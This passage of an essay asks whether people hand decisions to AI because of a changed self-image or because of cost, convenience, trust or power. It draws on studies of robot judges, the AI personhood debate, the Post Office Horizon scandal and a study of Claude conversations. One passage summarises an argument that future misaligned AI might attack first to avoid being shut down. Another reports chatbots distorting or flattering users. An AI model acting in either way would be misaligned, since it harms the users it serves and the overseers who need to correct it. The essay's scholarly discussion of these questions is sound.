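Voters may not share the reasons that legislators give. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings that differed only in whether the judge was a human or an AI program, whether the person concerned got a hearing, and whether the judge's reasoning was easy or hard to follow.

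Participants rated the human judges as fairer. But a hearing and understandable reasons raised the AI judge's ratings too, and an AI judge that offered both was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Participants' beliefs about accuracy and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case explained more of the gap than their beliefs about whether the judge understood the person's point of view. If that is right, much of the public's preference for human judges rests on a belief that they are more accurate and thorough, which could become false as software improves.

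Comparing a considerate machine with a careless human can mislead, though. A court that uses AI judges to save money may not spend the savings on hearings. The result also shows only that people might accept an AI judge as fair, and a defendant could rate a hearing as fair but still have nobody to hold responsible if it went wrong.

Concerns about accuracy can also reflect concerns about how a machine represents people. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), by David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon, reports four laboratory experiments and one with 1,654 people in a large organisation. People thought that an algorithm assessing staff would reduce them to numbers and miss their circumstances, so they assumed that it used less accurate information than a human manager who reached the same decision. A claimant who calls the software inaccurate may mean that it doesn't account for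 circumstances such as her father's death.

In the nine studies of Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), participants disliked letting machines make moral decisions in law, medicine, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They objected partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. They minded less when the machine only advised a person, which is roughly what the AI Act's recital on judges allows.

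Gizem Yalcin and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,822 people for *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023). Participants recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when a case was emotionally complicated, and technical difficulty did not have the same effect. Weizenbaum's distinction between calculating and judging seems to match what many people feel.

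So people have both kinds of reason, and the mixture probably varies from case to case. Dong and colleagues' survey suggests that people still slightly prefer the public servant when accuracy and speed are equal. All these studies used imaginary cases, and most of the answers date from before people had much experience with chatbots that discuss a problem at length. Bigman and Gray's participants disliked machine judges partly because machines seemed unable to think. People who now watch AI solve problems that defeated experts may drop that objection and object only that machines seem unable to feel.

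### Could a machine answer for itself?

Some proposals would make AI itself responsible for the harm it causes by treating it as a legal person. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so the status doesn't depend on having feelings. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year, and by 2020 Parliament also opposed it.

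The main objection, set out by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), is that personhood would protect the companies behind the machine. The law normally controls legal persons by threatening something they or the people behind them care about, such as money or liberty. A robot may care about neither, and its maker could leave it with no assets. Suppose a software company registers its benefits program as a legal person and gives it $10,000. The program wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, and they lose their home. They sue and are awarded $50,000. If only the program is liable, they collect $10,000 and the company owes them nothing.

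A version of this defence came up in a case decided in 2024 by a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer, Jake Moffatt, false information about refunds for bereavement fares, and the airline denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The sum was small, but the same reasoning would protect another claimant in Moffatt's position.

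Several US states have ruled out AI personhood by statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law lists AI with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah's also covers plants and bodies of water, so the laws were probably aimed partly at the campaign to give legal rights to rivers and lakes. They don't show that legislators had thought hard about what separates people from machines. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 is more directly about AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible for harm. The declaration depends on a view of what machines are, but the liability rule would work equally well without it.

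Such bans may be easier to avoid than they look. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that under American company law, someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's instructions and then withdraw, leaving the program in control of a legal person. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this. If courts did, a program could run a company even in a state that refused to recognise AI as a person.

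Legal status for AI can be justified without believing that AI is conscious. Supporters of limited personhood point out that the law created the company partly to give creditors someone to sue. When an AI agent acts for thousands of users and has no identifiable operator, its victims have nobody to sue, as happened in the OpenClaw incident. If the law required each agent to register and hold insurance, victims would at least have a fund to claim from. In the hypothetical benefits program case, compulsory cover of $50,000 would pay the family in full. But the law could just as easily require the company to hold the insurance, so this argument is strongest where no company or operator can be found.

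Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) for letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. They imagine future systems whose goals differ from ours. If people can switch such a system off or take whatever it has, its best protection may be to attack first, and people who expect that have reason to attack before it does. Both sides would do better at peace, but neither can trust the other. With these rights in place, each side could gain more from continued trade than from conflict.

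This assumes that the systems can't just take what they want, and that people still have something to sell. AI systems that keep their earnings could also become richer than the people they trade with, even if both sides sign every contract willingly. Kulveit and colleagues would see a danger in this, since they suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets to preserve human influence. Others would give AI legal protection for its own sake if it turned out to have experiences, and that argument does depend on what minds are.

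Legal personhood could make an AI pay damages, but accountability requires more than payment. A model might meet Bovens's definition of accountability if the law also let it reverse its own decisions, and if it gave its real reasons and had something to lose when it was wrong. The demand for someone who can answer for a decision would then no longer require a human. Anyone who still wanted a human would have to argue that only a human may judge a human, which is harder to defend.

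Legislators don't have to settle that to protect the family. They could let an AI agent hold money to compensate its victims, and keep the company that deployed it liable for any damages the money doesn't cover. But a company that stays liable has much less reason to want its software to be a person.

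## Are people giving up control because their self-image has changed, or for other reasons?

Suppose a county benefits office drops human review, and a survey finds that most of its staff think of judgement as a kind of processing. The survey wouldn't show that this belief caused the decision. The county may have been short of money, the staff may have been glad to lose a dull task, the director may have trusted the software too much, or the state may have required the change. All of these could happen in an office whose staff revere human judgement, and they could adopt the belief later to excuse the decision.

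### Five explanations

| Explanation | Who gives up control | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Changed self-image | People who see minds as machines, even when software is no cheaper, easier or more accurate | A fuller idea of what people are |
| Cost and competition | Offices and firms under the most financial pressure, whatever they believe | Money, or cheaper human review |
| Convenience | Busy people, for tasks they find tedious | Making it slightly harder to delegate |
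| Misplaced trust | People who can't tell when software is wrong | Seeing its mistakes |
| Concentrated power | People who never agreed to it | Votes, unions and lawyers |

Convenience and misplaced trust are easy to confuse because either can lead a caseworker to click "approve" without checking the case. If she does it for convenience, she knows she skipped the check, but if she trusts the software, she thinks the case didn't need checking.

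The way people want their own cases handled can help show whether they hand decisions to software because of their self-image or because of their power over others. A director who sincerely regards judgement as processing should be content for software to rule on her own pension. But if she is imposing software on claimants because they can't refuse it, she would probably ask for a person to decide hers.

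Saving time is often the stated reason. When the British government announced that police would use AI to review and summarise evidence, it said this would free officers from paperwork. According to *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, an average fraud case contains over 4 million documents. At one document a minute, an officer would need more than 30 working years to read them, so someone could want software for the job without thinking poorly of detectives.

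Misplaced trust has a more specific cause, which is that AI systems mostly give no warning when they are wrong. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) point out that people who use older equipment learn to recognise when it is failing. A radiologist, for example, can see that a patient has breathed during an MRI scan and will pause the scan. With AI, a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one, so users have to rely on the system's general reputation.

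Buijsman and colleagues also cite studies in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI, and in which auditors who had mainly worked with support software were worse at auditing. A researcher could easily mistake these effects for a change in self-image, but a doctor can lose confidence in a skill without changing her view of human beings.

The weak version of the worry is compatible with all four rival explanations, because it is only the claim that a changed self-image removes people's resistance to other causes. If that claim is right and two offices are under the same pressure to hand control to AI, the office whose staff see people as machines will do so sooner.

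### The Post Office and its computer

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. Errors in Horizon made it show shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, took many subpostmasters to court. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* gives an average of six convictions a year in the years before Horizon.

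One of those convicted, Jo Hamilton, later told Computer Weekly that prosecutors should have to show the computer was working, instead of leaving defendants to show that it wasn't. She was objecting to the legal presumption that computers work properly. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that this became a burden as the volume of computer evidence grew. When the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, asked for views in 1995, the Post Office called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

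The Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the change took effect in 2000, according to the Law Gazette. Courts then relied on a common-law presumption that began as a rule about much simpler devices. The lawyer David Allen Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, quotes its classic wording that, without evidence to the contrary, "the courts will presume that mechanical instruments were in order". A defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that the computer was faulty, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have shown this.

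Nothing in this history suggests that judges or jurors had come to see human beings as machines. The prosecutions even depended on a contrast between the two. Unlike a computer, a subpostmaster might want the money in the till, so when their accounts disagreed, only the subpostmaster had a motive to lie. The courts also held subpostmasters fully responsible, which people don't usually do with a faulty device. If the courts had come to trust a printout over a person's word, that could simply be because they thought computers rarely make mistakes.

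Misplaced trust explains the jurors' decisions better than the Post Office's conduct. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate problems with Horizon properly or to disclose them to defendants. The Labour peer Lord Beamish said in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that the Post Office had also spent more than £100 million of public money to "defend the indefensible". An organisation that merely trusted its software would have welcomed a proper test of it. The Post Office investigated the alleged crimes, prosecuted them and controlled the evidence, so it could maintain its version of events long after others had begun to doubt it. That power best explains why the injustice lasted so long, although cost helps to explain why lawmakers relaxed the rule.

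Cases involving Capture, an older program that the Post Office supplied, suggest that the presumption was not the whole problem. Branches used Capture in the 1990s, when section 69 still required prosecutors to prove that their computer worked, and prosecutors won convictions that campaigners now dispute. There are probably fewer than 30 such cases, and the Post Office is opposing the first to reach the Court of Appeal. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. If the court agrees, then section 69 did not protect these people either.

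The public cared a great deal once it knew about the scandal. In January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed a drama about it that revealed nothing new but prompted the government to act quickly, and within five months Parliament had quashed hundreds of convictions in a single Act. Most viewers had not been paying attention before, but they evidently still minded when an institution trusts a machine over a person.

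Their sympathy has not yet changed the presumption. In January 2025 the government asked for expert views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which sums up the current rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. In March 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Under her amendment, if a defendant had reasonable grounds to challenge computer evidence, the court could admit it only if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

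Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords he had the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He was willing to accept this for now, but complained that it left the presumption in place. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill had become an Act by 8 May, according to UK Parliament. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June, does not change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence.

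Beamish thought the government had treated the problem as "too hard to deal with". Computers are now so common that a strict rule could slow down ordinary trials. But Parallel Parliament records that Arbuthnot read out the minister's own comparisons with other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict authentication process. Their criminal courts still function. Whether people see themselves as machines seems unlikely to explain why England's approach differs from theirs.

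### Reviewers who miss the mistakes

Requiring a person to check the computer's answer may not help much. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some let staff override it at their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human review. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do any of the things the policies require.

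A conscientious person reviewing software's decisions can add more errors than they remove, even if they think very highly of human judgement. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 30 wrong. A caseworker checks them all, catches half of the mistakes, and wrongly overrules 2% of the 970 correct decisions. She removes 15 errors and adds about 19, leaving about 34 mistakes instead of 30.

Green's second criticism is that requiring a human reviewer can let powerful organizations avoid blame. The requirement can make a bad algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the junior employee who approved the decision.

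Policies that require human review often appeal to human rights and dignity, but Green complains that officials rarely cite evidence that such review serves those values. If he is right, oversight can fail even when the people who designed it hold the values that seeing ourselves as machines is supposed to weaken. This counts against treating weak oversight as a sign of weak respect for human beings. However, much of the research Green draws on concerns tools such as risk scores for defendants, and reviewers may do better or worse with current models that can produce arguments for their answers.

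Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, rather than rely on someone to catch each error. The justification would have to include evidence that any planned human review works, and the public would have to review and approve it. A change in self-image could do more damage under this system than under the present one, because voters who no longer cared about human judgement could approve almost any justification.

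### A week of conversations with Claude

People who use a chatbot at home usually aren't forced to by a manager or a budget, so cost and power explain less of what they do. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic when the study appeared in January 2026, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

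The study counts someone as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill or deferring to someone who knows more does not count by itself. Since the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person valued, they mostly measured the potential for these harms. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, or the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. A language model then rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

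Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the others appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretting or disowning something they had done in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not return to the chatbot to say so.

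The exact rates depend on the model's ratings. More than 95% of these were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a "mild" case as "moderate" and still be within that margin.

The study doesn't measure what users think a human being is. It includes users' self-concept among the things that conversations could distort, but this refers to cases such as Claude agreeing with someone who claimed to be a prophet. The closest example of a user describing themselves as a machine is the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone", in a summary of severe dependence. The summaries use illustrative phrases rather than exact quotations, and a person who talks this way may be describing exhaustion or illness rather than a theory of the mind.

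Convenience and trust fit the conversations better than a changed self-image does. Users asked for complete messages to send to partners and relatives, and often accepted them with a word like "perfect". Those who treated Claude as an authority most often cast it as an expert or mentor. Some demeaned themselves by calling it "Master" and themselves its servant, but that isn't the same as seeing themselves as machines. Some who sent Claude's messages later regretted it with phrases like "it wasn't me", so they must still have had an idea of what they would have said themselves.

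Two other results are harder to interpret. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They might approve because Claude saved them trouble or flattered them, or because they no longer mind handing over their judgement. Transcripts can't show which of these reasons is right, but asking the users might.

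### Who objected in 2026

The US midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that many people still cared about human control over AI, since politicians would otherwise have had little to gain from defending it. AI was a newly prominent issue in those elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the publication Transformer, campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and those favouring AI safety did well, though AI seems to have decided few races.

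Most of this opposition seems to come from people defending ordinary interests. A voter can object to a higher electricity bill whatever she thinks about the mind. The worry about children may depend more on such views, since parents who don't want their son to befriend a chatbot presumably think a human friend offers something more. But they may just fear bad advice.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain warning signs, and pause the development of advanced AI. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither proposal has become law. The proposals show that some politicians want to keep control of AI, but not why, since a legislator could support them purely out of fear for people's jobs or lives.

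Mathematicians gave a reason that concerns self-understanding more directly. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They argued that the real goal is understanding and that solving problems is only a proxy for it.

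This is close to Vallor's objection to judging people by their performance on tasks, and it comes from people whom AI has begun to match at the task that made them famous. If being outperformed led people to see themselves as slower machines, mathematicians should be among the first to do so. These 25 instead moved towards contrasting themselves with machines. They also have a great deal of prestige to protect, so it suits them to conclude that solving problems was never the point just as machines get good at it. But mathematicians valued understanding long before this. Many were dissatisfied with the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem because it checked a huge number of cases without giving much insight.

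For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper to have a video in which an author explains the work. One reason, according to the committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference also limits authors to five submissions and makes all submissions public under the authors' names.

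STOC lets both authors and reviewers use AI. A profession that wanted only to protect its members from machines would ban it. Under the rule, a person must understand the result and answer for it, whoever or whatever found it. But the committee also had a practical motive, because reviewers badly needed a way to discourage careless papers. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665. If the committee kept the videos even after submissions fell back to 800, that would be better evidence that it values human understanding for its own sake.

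The political resistance mostly doesn't depend on a particular view of human beings, though the mathematicians' resistance probably does. The mathematicians also show how interests and self-understanding can support each other. People who are about to lose something have a reason to work out why it matters, and may then find an argument that persuades others who have nothing to lose. But mathematicians can act on their argument because they run their own conferences, whereas benefits claimants can't rewrite the rules of the office that judges them, however clearly they understand what is missing.

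### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could survey the same adults every six months for three years. In the first survey, before any questions about oversight, they would measure self-image by asking how far human thought works like a language model, which abilities are essential to being human, and whether the answers apply to the participant as well as to strangers. They would also record how much participants use AI, how accurate they think it is and whether it threatens their jobs.

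Later surveys would repeat these questions and add Dong and colleagues' question about benefits claims, with the person and the program equally fast and accurate. Each participant could also earn a $20 bonus for careful answers and would choose whether a person or a program decided if they had earned it. Choosing the person would cost them a dollar.

The researchers could then randomly change one condition at a time:

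- To test cost, they would vary the price of the human judge.
- To test convenience, they would make some participants fill in an extra form to get one.
- To test trust, they would show some participants the program's past mistakes.
- To test power, they would ask some participants to choose for themselves and others to choose for a stranger.

If people want a human judge for themselves but would have a computer program judge strangers, a general belief that minds are machines can't be the reason. If they care less about having a human judge both for themselves and for strangers, even when the human and the program are equal in price, effort and accuracy, self-image becomes a more plausible explanation.

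The order of events matters too. If some participants come to see minds as more machine-like in the second survey, and their preference for a human judge falls in the third, that would support the claim that changed self-understanding weakens values. If the preference falls first and the machine view comes later, people are probably justifying a choice they have already made. Order alone can't prove a cause, because losing a job to software could change both the view and the preference at different speeds. The researchers could also assign some participants at random to months of regular chatbot use.

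Such a study would need about 3,100 people remaining at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05 between the two changes. If 30% dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,500. A correlation that small would explain only 0.25% of the variation between people, though it could still matter in a close vote.

A panel study of individuals can't show whether institutions weaken as a result. To test that, researchers could use the new federal penalties for errors in food aid, which begin at an error rate of 6%. States just above 6% have a financial reason to automate that states just below it don't have, but residents of both probably see human beings in much the same way. Before the penalties start, researchers could survey the staff of benefits offices in both groups of states, and then record which offices drop human review.

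If offices above the 6% line drop it regardless of what their staff believe, cost is the best explanation. If offices facing the same penalty drop it sooner when their staff see people as machines, the weak version gains support. Support for the strong version would require that offices below the line drop it too, mainly where respect for human judgement had already faded. Few states are likely to fall close to 6%, so the comparison would be rough, but it would at least measure beliefs before anyone needed them as an excuse.
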